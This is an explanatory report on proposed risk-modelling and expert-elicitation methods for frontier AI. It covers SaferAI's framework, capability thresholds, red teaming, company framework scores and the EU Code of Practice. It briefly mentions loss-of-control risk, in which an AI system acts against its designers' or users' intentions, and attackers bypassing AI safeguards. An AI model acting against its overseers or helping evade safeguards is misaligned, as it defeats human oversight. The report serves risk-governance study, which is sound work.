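# Risk pathway modeling and expert elicitation in proposed risk management frameworks for frontier AI

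## What are these proposals, and what gap do they claim to fill?

Risk management means identifying how an activity could cause harm, judging how likely and how severe the harm would be, and deciding what to do about it. Nuclear operators, airlines and banks do this under rules that regulators write and enforce through inspections. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly done it under policies they write themselves. Since February 2025, SaferAI, a non-profit, and several academic groups have proposed managing AI risks more as these older industries manage theirs. They would break each harm into a chain of events, for instance from a criminal, through the capabilities of an AI model, to the eventual damage, and estimate each link using published evidence and panels of experts.

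### What developers do now

The developers' own policies are called frontier safety frameworks. In a framework, a company sets out which severe risks it tracks, the capability levels at which it acts, and what it then does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve used capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would call for new precautions if a model had them.

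Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses what is usually called an "if-then" arrangement, in which a mitigation follows if a test shows a given capability. OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it keeps a threat model, which describes the specific severe harms that could follow, and derives two thresholds from it. In biology, a model counts as "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It counts as "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole engineering or synthesis process through connected equipment without a human. OpenAI tests its models for these abilities and commits to holding back a High model until safeguards sufficiently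 minimise the risk, and to having safeguards in place for a Critical model even during development.

### The proposals in order

The main papers that want more than this are the following.

- Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (February 2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lay out a full process for a developer, from looking for risks to deciding who in the company answers for them.
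- Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (March 2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ask cybersecurity experts to turn a model's test results into the probability that one step of an attack succeeds.
- Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (April 2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, rework a nuclear and aerospace method for AI and supply a workbook for assessors.
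- Chin (August 2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps step-by-step routes to harm for six catastrophic risks, without numbers.
- Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (December 2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compare five safety-critical industries and make SaferAI's general case.
- Murray, Barrett and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give SaferAI's six-step procedure for producing numerical estimates.
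- Murray, Quarks and colleagues (December 2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply that procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack.
- Jackson, Raman and colleagues (January 2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose setting thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities.
- Jackson, Raman and colleagues (September 2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, collect the questions still open after a workshop of 22 experts.

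This literature is small, and its authors overlap. SaferAI staff wrote or co-wrote six of the nine papers, and Wisakanto is a co-author of the workshop paper. Agreement among the papers, including about what is wrong with current practice, is therefore not independent confirmation.

### The complaint about capability thresholds

Murray and colleagues argue in their methodology paper that developers set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of the risk. The amount of harm also depends on who uses a capability, which targets they choose and which steps must succeed between the attempt and the harm. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk calculation, never as its result. In their pilot study, Murray and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's published assessment of its o1 model, which contained many separate measurements of biological capability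 but did not translate them into real-world risk.

Several practical problems follow. In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues point out that if nobody measures a risk, nobody can tell how much a mitigation lowers it or whether the mitigation is enough. Testing abilities one at a time also misses combinations that are dangerous even though each ability alone falls below the level of concern. Jackson and colleagues add in their workshop paper that such omissions can make a risk assessment too high or too low. Campos and colleagues found that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. A company's tolerance then has to be guessed from the mitigations it chooses, and it can drift upwards as models improve.

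The complaint is partly fair. According to METR, threat models inform the thresholds, and Google DeepMind derives its own from an analysis of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. The thresholds that Jackson and colleagues collected for their January 2026 paper often name an actor or a target. Amazon's refers to a moderately skilled attacker, OpenAI's to reasonably hardened targets, and Google DeepMind's to additional expected harm. Meta goes further than the rest. It starts from an outcome, such as an automated break-in to a fully patched corporate network, describes a scenario that leads to it, and then lists the abilities a model would need. But the ability listed for that outcome is skill at hacking puzzles of professional difficulty, so Meta also ends up testing a capability.

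So developers do consider actors and targets when they set thresholds. But none of these threshold definitions comes with an estimate of how many such attackers exist, how often they would try, how often they would succeed, or how much harm they would cause. The complaint still holds, but only about these missing estimates.

Campos and colleagues retain the if-then logic of current practice and expect capability to remain the most important signal a developer watches, but they want the threshold to follow from a stated risk tolerance. Their fictional example links a score of 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to a required level of security, chosen to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They concede that current methods cannot establish such links rigorously.

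Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers are to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities and may add risk estimates if they wish. But the Code also calls for risk modeling by "state of the art" methods, and the workshop paper notes that it doesn't define the phrase. The proposals in effect offer methods that could meet that description.

### The vocabulary, with a frying pan

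A pan of hot oil on a kitchen stove is enough to fix the terms on which the rest depends.

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a pan of hot oil that could burn down a kitchen. Chin takes this definition from international standards and classes a model's dangerous capabilities as hazards because they also have good uses. For example, the biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon also serves medical research.

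*Risk identification* means finding and describing hazards and the ways they could lead to harm. For example, someone walks through the kitchen and notices the pan and the curtains hanging next to it.

A *risk pathway* is the sequence of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. For example, a cook leaves the room while oil is heating, the oil overheats and catches fire, the flames reach the curtains, and the kitchen burns.

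*Risk estimation* assigns likelihood and severity to risks already identified. Suppose, with invented figures, that the household fries 50 times a year and the cook walks away one time in 25. That makes two unattended pans a year. If one unattended pan in 100 ignites, and one such fire in four reaches the curtains, the kitchen burns 2 × 1/100 × 1/4 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years. At $40,000 a fire, the expected loss is $200 a year. SaferAI similarly multiplies how often someone starts the sequence by the probability that it runs to the end and by the harm. A *risk model*, as distinct from an AI model, is a pathway laid out in this way with a number for each factor.

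A *Delphi study* is one way to get estimates from experts when records are missing. For example, a household could ask ten fire officers how often unattended cooking oil ignites. Each officer gives a figure and reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the officers may revise their figures in the next round. According to Touzet and colleagues, this design is meant to limit groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities.

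The kitchen example also illustrates the complaint about capability thresholds, which here would be limits on how hot the burner gets. Two households with identical burners can face very different risks if one cook never leaves the room and the other does. If the family starts keeping a lid by the stove, so that only one fire in 20 reaches the curtains, the expected loss falls from $200 to $40 a year, even though the burner is as hot as before.

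Risk identification and risk estimation are separate skills, and an assessor can be good at one and poor at the other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey organised around the international standards for risk management, accordingly treats identification and analysis as different stages. The fire officers in the Delphi study answered a question about oil but were not asked to identify other dangers in the house.

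### A new domain, a new pathway or a new factor

A method may find small or large omissions from the list. Suppose someone checks the kitchen a second time. They might learn that the new stove heats faster than the old one, so unattended oil ignites more often. This is a new factor within a known pathway, and it changes one number. They might instead realise that a panicking cook could throw water on the burning oil and be badly hurt by the burst of flame, which is a new pathway within the known domain of kitchen fires. Or they might discover that the boiler leaks carbon monoxide, which belongs to a new risk domain that even a careful estimate of the risk from frying would leave out.

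The same levels exist in AI. Campos and colleagues give models that accept very long inputs as an example of a new factor. Analysts had assumed that a model adds to biological risk through what it learned in training, but a user can give these models the relevant material in the input. The harm and most of the route to it are unchanged, but one step has become easier in a way the earlier analysis left out. A developer would identify a new pathway if it had worked out how AI could help break into corporate networks and then realised that AI could also run long romance or investment scams from start to finish. A developer that had considered only weapons and hacking would add a new domain if it began to consider mass manipulation of opinion.

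Success with factors says little about success with domains, because the search works differently. Someone looking for a missing factor already has the pathway, and can take its steps one by one and ask what might make each easier or harder. Carbon monoxide is not on any step of the frying-pan pathway. Going over those steps more carefully would not bring it up, and neither would adding ten more fire officers to the panel. In SaferAI's numerical method, the choice of a domain is part of the first step, before any pathway exists, so whatever the later steps uncover will lie inside it. (SaferAI's wider framework has a separate stage for finding risks.)

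A missing domain is also harder to notice than a missing factor. A missing factor makes one estimate wrong, and later evidence about that kind of incident may expose the error. If a domain is missing, the total leaves out its risk but still looks complete. For this reason, participants in the workshop reported by Jackson and colleagues suggested treating many current risk models as lower bounds, which are useful for comparing interventions but much less useful for showing that a system is safe.

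The lines between these levels are not perfectly sharp. Meta puts scams under cybersecurity, but another company might treat fraud as a separate domain, in which case the same discovery would count as a new domain. The sensible test is to compare the discovery with the list the analysts were using before they looked. A discovery's level doesn't determine how surprising it is. Wisakanto and colleagues sort risks by how aware assessors are of them and how well they understand them, from known risks to "unknown unknowns". A new factor can surprise everyone, while a domain that is new to one company may have been discussed elsewhere for years.

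### What the proposals take from older industries

The case for copying other industries rests mainly on the comparison by Touzet and colleagues, who found that all five industries combine two approaches. In probabilistic analysis, analysts try to cover the full range of possible accidents and estimate how likely each is. In deterministic analysis, they choose certain severe conditions that the system must survive, however improbable.

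| Industry | Probabilistic side | Deterministic side |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Analysts trace thousands of accident sequences and assign a frequency to each | The plant must withstand a fixed set of severe accidents, such as a major coolant pipe break |
| Civil aviation | Operators rank hazards on a grid of likelihood and severity | An aircraft must still climb after an engine fails at the worst point of take-off |
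| Cybersecurity | Simulations express expected losses in money | Severity scores rate known flaws, largely leaving aside how likely an attack is |
| Finance | Banks estimate the loss that they will exceed only rarely | Regulators test banks against a fixed, severe downturn |
| Submarines | Engineers use probabilities selectively, mainly for new technology such as lithium-ion batteries | US Navy certification accepts only evidence that someone can verify, such as tests of the hull |

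The proposals borrow mostly from probabilistic methods. Nuclear analysts draw pathways as event trees, which start from an initial fault and branch forward through what might happen next, or as fault trees, which start from the disaster and work back to the combinations of causes. They also set the precedent for using expert panels where data are scarce. Finance and nuclear power both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random values from the range given for each step and records the spread of the totals. SaferAI takes its set of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics. The model for an explicit risk tolerance comes from aviation, where the US regulator requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

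The deterministic side is harder to transfer to AI. Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, which would require proof rather than an estimate. They accept that nobody can supply such proof for current models. Engineers design a reactor from parts whose behaviour they understand, and can agree on a list of accidents it has to survive. Developers train a large model on data without specifying its internal logic, people use it for almost anything, and no stable list of accidents exists. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that could be proved safe.

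Even the probabilistic half may fit AI less well than the analogy suggests. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can name most failure modes in advance, and that AI systems in open-ended use do not meet that condition. Nuclear analysts have also been surprised, for example by the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modeling with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, but their survey describes what those industries do without separating the effect of modeling from the effects of better equipment, training or inspection.

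They also draw a lesson about authority from these industries, where regulators often require risk modeling and international bodies often write the standards for it. For AI, they outline an arrangement in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with a risk tolerance set beforehand.

### Why scenarios and numbers belong together

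Touzet and colleagues found two lines of work in AI research that were seldom combined. Some groups wrote scenarios, but these often covered only one domain and didn't trace the full chain of events to harm. Others produced numbers, usually capability scores, without basing them on detailed scenarios. Touzet and colleagues' central recommendation is to integrate scenario building with quantification.

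Without a scenario, analysts tend to estimate whatever is easy to measure. If a good test exists for one step of an attack, they put a figure on that step, even if another step determines whether the attack works. They also need the scenario to see how the probabilities depend on one another. The one-in-four chance that the curtains catch fire applies only if the oil is already burning. Touzet and colleagues use the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal access. Attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so an analyst who assumes that every attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed will underestimate the chance that one eventually does.

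A scenario without numbers can show that something might happen, but it gives a developer with a limited budget no way to compare precautions or decide which of many plausible scenarios to prepare for.

Even a combined procedure has to be selective. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily foresee every sequence of events through which a general-purpose technology might cause harm, so they concentrate on the scenarios that probably contribute most to the total risk. This is a reasonable use of limited effort, but analysts can rank only the scenarios that someone has already thought of.

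## How does SaferAI's framework look for risks?

SaferAI's framework has a stage for collecting risks before anyone ranks them, which Campos and colleagues split into three activities. Developers review the risks that researchers have already described, testers probe the model for risks that nobody has described, and analysts work out step by step how each risk could lead to harm. The framework relies mostly on the testers to catch unlisted hazards, because only they are assigned to look for new ones.

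### Known risks, and when a developer may drop one

The review starts from published lists of risks. Campos and colleagues suggest a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues and the AI Risk Repository, a large database of risks from earlier classifications. These lists include only risks that earlier authors thought of. A developer may exclude a listed risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the developer's model, and must justify and document the decision. For example, the developer of a model that only transcribes speech could presumably exclude biological weapons.

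The rule matters most where evidence is thin. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI out of its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes Cohere's reason, that studies of these risks are methodologically immature and often lack clear threat models. Anthropic consulted experts about highly persuasive models and concluded that nobody yet understood the capability well enough for the company to make commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company policies. Neither reason would justify leaving out a risk under SaferAI's rule, because an immature literature can't produce scientific agreement that the risk is negligible.

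A developer who followed the exclusion rule strictly would end up with a long list of risks, including some that nobody can yet test for. Campos and colleagues address this later by letting developers concentrate on the scenarios with the most severe and probable harms. This leaves a gap in the rule's protection, because analysts can rank a remaining risk low without scientific agreement, and it can then get almost no attention.

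### Open-ended red teaming

In ordinary red teaming, testers attack a system to see whether it fails in a particular way, such as by explaining how to make a weapon. Open-ended red teamers also look for risks outside the categories chosen beforehand. Campos and colleagues want both company staff and outsiders to do this work, with enough expertise, time and access to the model. They also want the developer to promise not to interfere with or suppress the outsiders' findings.

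When testers find something, the developer assesses it in stages. Early on, analysts might draw a fishbone diagram, which shows an event's possible causes as branches leading to it. If the finding proves significant, they review it more thoroughly and model the new risk. The framework is less specific about how to search. Campos and colleagues ask for a method that systematically explores the system for new hazards, and they recommend OpenAI's model card for GPT-4o as a foundation. But their description of the search doesn't include a minimum effort or a way to tell when the team has looked hard enough.

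The framework's example of a discovery is long context length, which lets a user supply biological material that a model did not learn in training. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts had given a poorly trained group a 2% chance of completing the planning step with a model's help. Red teamers then load technical papers into the prompt, and the analysts raise the figure to 6% after seeing the results. If nothing else changes, the risk along the whole pathway triples. The developer must then reconsider its tests, because questions about what the model remembers no longer measure how much it can help. Removing dangerous papers from the training data also becomes less effective.

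Campos and colleagues say the exercise is mainly meant to find new factors like this one, which the earlier risk modeling missed. They also mention new hazards and novel severe risks, so a team could report a whole new domain. But red teams study a model's behaviour in test sessions, which are a good way to notice unexpected capabilities but a poor way to notice harms that appear only when millions of people rely on the same model or when several companies' systems interact.

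The schedule also makes small discoveries easier to act on than large ones. Campos and colleagues want developers to build the risk models and set the tolerance and thresholds before the final training run, so that this work doesn't delay a release. Open-ended red teaming comes later, during training and before deployment. If it finds a new factor, developers have to correct an estimate and perhaps a threshold, but a new domain would need its own tolerance, risk models and safeguards while the company is preparing to release the model.

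### From pathways to thresholds

Analysts next turn the risks from the literature and red teaming into detailed scenarios, each a chain of measurable steps. Campos and colleagues expect this work to reveal more routes to harm, because they credit event trees and fault trees with uncovering many of the risks in nuclear power and aviation. They want developers to document the methods, experts and scenarios, and to share these records with relevant stakeholders.

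Developers then have to connect the scenarios to a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% cap on the yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This tolerance expresses probability as a number but describes severity only in words, which they regard as a short-term compromise. They would eventually express both as numbers. In principle, they want regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process, as aviation regulators do. Until then, they ask developers to set one openly and consult the public.

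Nobody can observe a 10% chance directly, so the developer needs signals it can measure. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, is a proxy for the level of danger. A key control indicator, such as the success rate of attempts to bypass the safeguards, is a proxy for how well they work. The developer pairs each risk threshold with a control threshold. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguards must reach the control threshold, and if they can't, development stops until they can.

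The tolerance and the two thresholds depend on one another, so fixing any two determines the third. Suppose a model with a certain hacking score and no safeguards would create a 40% yearly chance of damage to infrastructure (the figures are again invented). To meet the 10% tolerance, the safeguards must remove three-quarters of that risk. For a stronger model that would create an 80% chance, they must remove seven-eighths. Campos and colleagues note that few mitigations exist for the most serious risks, so in practice developers mostly have to adjust the model's capabilities.

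Omissions make the estimated total too low. If the analysts missed a second, independent route to the same damage with an 8% chance each year, the true total would be about 17%, even though no indicator had crossed its threshold.

Campos and colleagues would use expert surveys to choose the tasks for a risk indicator. For example, a Delphi panel could decide which hacking task a model would have to complete before it added 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company. Developers could then build a benchmark from such tasks, so that its scores would relate to real-world risk.

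This approach suits some domains better than others. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate for quantification because organisations already record incidents, and because small AI-enabled attacks will probably come before large ones. They find the severity of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its designers or users, much harder to estimate. For such risks they recommend tiers based on representative scenarios, or on capabilities if scenarios don't work either. They also expect "unknown unknown" risks to appear, which developers can't place in any tier until someone has identified them.

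### How twelve companies scored

SaferAI has also turned the framework into a grading scheme, which Stelling and colleagues used to grade the published frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Risk identification makes up a quarter of the total grade. Within that quarter, the treatment of known risks counts for 40%, the search for unknown risks for 20% and risk modeling for 40%.

| Company | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modeling | Identification overall |
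|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| Meta | 18% | 0% | 41% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 13% | 22% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 31% | 22% |
| G42 | 25% | 7% | 15% | 17% |
| NVIDIA | 18% | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 4% | 12% |
| Amazon | 13% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 0% | 5% | 7% |
| Naver | 13% | 0% | 4% | 7% |
| Cohere | 10% | 0% | 9% | 7% |

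Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for unknown risks. Amazon and G42 earned a few points for suggesting that red teaming might reveal novel risks, and NVIDIA for saying it may test for emerging ones. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. It would reach 47% for risk identification overall but only 10% for unknown risks, so a company trying to improve on unknown risks could learn little from its competitors.

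Risk modeling scores vary more. Meta leads because it publishes threat scenarios and describes how it maps the causes of each catastrophic outcome. xAI comes second, mainly for listing five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. No company earned more than 10% for having a procedure to update its risk models with red-team findings, and eleven earned nothing. In the long-context example, these frameworks would let the company decide whether to revise the biological risk model.

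The marking scheme is less strict than the framework it is based on. A company can justify excluding a risk by citing the scientific literature, by relying on its own threat modeling if it is transparent about it, or by having named outside experts validate the exclusion. For known risks, the checklist covers only four broad areas, far fewer than the AI Risk Repository: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control, including AI that does AI research by itself. A company can also get full credit for searching for unknown risks even if it only looks for changed risks within domains it already tracks. Unknown risks account for 5% of the total grade, so a company could ignore them before release and still score up to 95%.

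A zero means that the framework contains no commitment to look, though the company may still do so. Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it, because outsiders can't tell whether the company still does it. Meta got zero for its search before release but 63% on a separate criterion for monitoring novel risks after release.

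The Future of Life Institute assessed five of the same frameworks more favorably. Under unknown risks, it lists OpenAI's red teaming and rewards for reported flaws, Google DeepMind's promise to keep assessing whether other domains could produce severe harm, and Meta's workshops in which experts look for new catastrophic outcomes. The workshops come closest to a search for new domains, but they depend on what experts can think of and don't have to involve exploring the model. The two assessments differ mainly in how much credit they give general statements. The Future of Life Institute, too, found no process in Anthropic's policy for identifying new domains before release, and none specifically for unknown risks in xAI's.

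SaferAI evaluates companies against criteria taken directly from its own framework, and Campos, Papadatos and Murray co-wrote both the framework and the evaluation. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, call their benchmark aspirational, and publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. Small differences between companies still deserve little weight. SaferAI gives Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard with a broader scope, Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 5%. The finding that companies lack commitments on unknown risks is more reliable, because anyone can check it by reading the companies' frameworks.

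The scores also go out of date quickly. A 2026 revision of the study grades Anthropic on its May 2025 policy because the company released a new version in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, aren't directly comparable with these because they covered all public documents.

### What developers say they already do

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) that developers already do threat modeling. This means working out how various actors might use frontier AI to cause harm and mapping the routes they could take. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how AI might contribute, or start from what a model can do and ask how someone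 might misuse it. The Forum recommends combining both approaches, using forecasts, expert surveys, workshops, tabletop exercises and the history of similar technologies.

This resembles SaferAI's risk modeling. The main disagreement is over which risks belong in a framework. The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks most useful for risks that share four features:

- The model makes the harm more likely than existing tools such as search engines do.
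- The harm could be severe and on a large scale, with many people hurt or tens of billions of dollars lost.
- A credible pathway leads to the harm, even if it is an unlikely one.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, leaving little time to react.

SaferAI keeps a known risk in its framework until scientists agree that it is negligible, whereas the Forum expects a risk to qualify before it enters a framework. When evidence is scarce, SaferAI would therefore include a risk that the Forum would leave out. For example, scientists have not agreed that the risk from AI that manipulates people's opinions is negligible, but developers may doubt that anyone has shown a credible pathway from it to extreme harm.

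The Forum has reasons to be selective. Many developers have other policies for less extreme risks, and frameworks can lead a company to halt development, which is a drastic response to a speculative danger. Limiting speculation also keeps testers focused on harms they can examine. But requiring a credible pathway works poorly for discovering new risks, since someone must trace the pathway before a risk can qualify. OpenAI also requires a risk to be measurable, which is even harder when the risk is new, but it keeps a second list of research categories, including nuclear and radiological risks, for dangers that need more work before it tracks them formally.

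The Frontier Model Forum reports that "some developers" look for unknown risks by studying how people use released models or by consulting experts from fields outside the current domains. They can then apply the four features to any risks they find. The Forum lists better methods of risk identification as future work. It also explains why members' estimates remain mostly qualitative. Nuclear engineers can often calculate risk from past component failures, but AI developers have few comparable records and face adversaries who choose their methods deliberately.

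### What the EU Code requires

Companies can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. The safety chapter applies only to models with what the Act calls systemic risk, and the experts who led its drafting assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2, 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcement, with an extra year for models released before August 2025.

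The Future of Life Institute lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must therefore assess manipulation even if they doubt the evidence for it. Under Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must also list other risks the model could pose. They start from the types of risk in an appendix and take account of incidents, near misses, monitoring of released models and information from the EU's AI Office. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk to decide which ones are systemic.

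Signatories write scenarios for each risk they identify, in whatever number and detail are "appropriate" (Measure 2.2). They gather evidence that doesn't depend on the model, for instance from literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels or interviews with members of the public (Measure 3.1). They also test the model (Measure 3.2) and build on the scenarios to model the risk, using methods that are at least state of the art (Measure 3.3). They must estimate both the probability and the severity of the risk (Measure 3.4), even if they define their risk tiers by capability alone, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate".

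The tests must include open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This resembles SaferAI's red teaming but comes at a different point, when the company is trying to better understand a risk it has already identified. Testers who follow the text closely would look for surprises within, say, cyber offence, and could well find a new factor there. The company would more likely add a new domain to its list because of incident reports, monitoring or outside warnings, and by then the danger may have begun to show. Signatories do accept the principle that they should extrapolate from trends in AI development and adoption when identifying risks, which gives them some reason to look further ahead.

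The Code goes further than the company frameworks on access for outsiders. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies zero on committing not to interfere with external findings. The Code's signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models and, where possible, to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. However, this access comes after release, while SaferAI wants outsiders to look for risks before release.

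Companies can build on some existing practices. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies for most of the measures it examined, though it did not assess legal compliance. The passages on risk modeling can lack detail. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe threat modeling in their frameworks, but that none sets out a specific method, a list of scenarios or a complete risk model. It also found that xAI doesn't combine its five weapon-making steps into scenarios.

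### Who decides what is state of the art?

Whether such practices satisfy Measure 3.3 depends on the meaning of "state of the art". The Future Society, a policy organisation, points out that the Code defines the term generally, as the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology". Jackson and colleagues therefore slightly overstated the problem when they wrote in their workshop paper that the Code leaves the term undefined. But the definition doesn't specify whether a company needs event trees, expert panels or numerical estimates.

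The Commission has defined "state of the art" more cautiously elsewhere. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the Commission's earlier request for technical standards under the AI Act. The request defined the term as consolidated knowledge that practitioners accept as good practice, which did not necessarily include experimental research. SaferAI's numerical methods probably would not have met this definition, because they are new and few people have tried them. They are more likely to meet the Code's definition, since they are arguably at the forefront of research even if companies haven't adopted them.

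Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) give the most direct guidance so far in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo. They find that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which measures qualify, how to settle competing claims or when to raise expectations. They propose that a method should be technically feasible, that its benefits should justify its burden, and that outsiders should be able to check it. The AI Office, advised by a panel of scientists, would monitor gaps in current practice, let anyone submit evidence about better methods, and then formally announce which ones meet the standard.

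Eder and colleagues also argue that companies' own practice shouldn't determine the standard by itself, and that scholars, civil society and independent experts should have a say. This is a good argument, because otherwise companies could keep the standard low by all doing little. But Papadatos of SaferAI, Chin and Wisakanto co-wrote the memo, and all three have proposed methods that might be endorsed through such a process. The memo's criteria would not guarantee that result, since they require a method to be available and "not aspirational", while SaferAI calls the benchmark it derived from its framework "aspirational". Supporters of the framework would therefore have to show that a company can carry out the whole procedure at a reasonable cost, including the search for unknown risks, for which no company has yet published a detailed commitment.

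## How do expert panels put numbers on the steps?

A risk model needs a value for each of its factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. For attackers without AI, analysts can take many of these values from crime statistics and past incidents. But they have no such records for attackers who use an AI system more capable than any yet released. SaferAI therefore asks cybersecurity experts to estimate the factors at several levels of AI capability, using a procedure from Murray and colleagues' methodology paper.

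### The question each expert answers

Suppose a participant has to estimate the chance that a criminal group gets its malware to run on a small company's computers. The organisers give her a description of the group and the company, a baseline (the estimated chance without AI), and a hacking task from a public benchmark. They then ask how likely the criminals would be to succeed at this step if they could use an AI system that could solve tasks up to this difficulty but no harder.

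"Hardest" here means that the imagined system solves this task, and any easier one, more than nine times out of ten, and usually fails at anything harder. The organisers encourage the expert to consider what else such a system could probably do, because the criminals will face problems that aren't in the benchmark. She also assumes that the criminals have already completed the previous step and got around any safeguards on the AI system.

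The question is about a level of capability rather than a particular product, so the experts' answers can remain useful after current models are replaced. Analysts can run a new model on the benchmark and look up the corresponding risk without consulting the experts again. Murray and colleagues accept that other evidence would be more informative, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI. But these studies are expensive, and each covers one model that may soon be out of date.

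### From a benchmark to a curve

For their cyber study, Murray and colleagues reviewed more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. They rejected the others, often because these used multiple-choice questions or relied on another language model to mark the answers. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" tasks, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and a model must detect, exploit or repair them. The analysts then matched each factor to whichever benchmark seemed more relevant. Neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people, so experts estimating steps such as phishing have to extrapolate from hacking ability.

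The benchmark tasks need an order of difficulty because otherwise there are too many possible results to ask experts about. A model can pass or fail each of 40 tasks, which allows about a trillion combinations. If solving a task implies solving all the easier ones, the hardest task a model solves is enough to describe what it can do.

Cybench measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. This measure is imperfect, since some tasks take long only because they are tedious. BountyBench has no equally good measure, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank its tasks in four ways: by giving each a difficulty score, by estimating how long a person would need, by repeatedly removing the easiest task left, and by repeatedly removing the hardest. They combined the four rankings with a Borda count, which gives each task points for its position in each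 ranking and adds them up. As a check, a cybersecurity expert separately ranked some of the tasks.

Asking about all 40 tasks would still be too much work, because with ten factors each expert would have to make 400 estimates per round. Murray and colleagues instead pick about five tasks at even intervals along the ranking, which reduces the number to about 50. They swap a task for one of its neighbours if that brings in a skill the others don't cover.

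The analysts plot the experts' answers for each factor against task difficulty and interpolate between the points. If the experts' average is 30% at one task and 40% at the next, the analysts assign about 35% to a model whose limit lies halfway between them. To place real models on the curve, they convert a benchmark score into a position in the task ranking. In October 2025, for example, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench to set the state of the art at a task called Labyrinth Linguist.

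They skip the curve for any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI, because AI can add little there.

### The IDEA protocol, round by round

SaferAI collects the estimates with the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi method whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, traces it to requests from the Australian government for better decisions about biosecurity. Researchers later refined it in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

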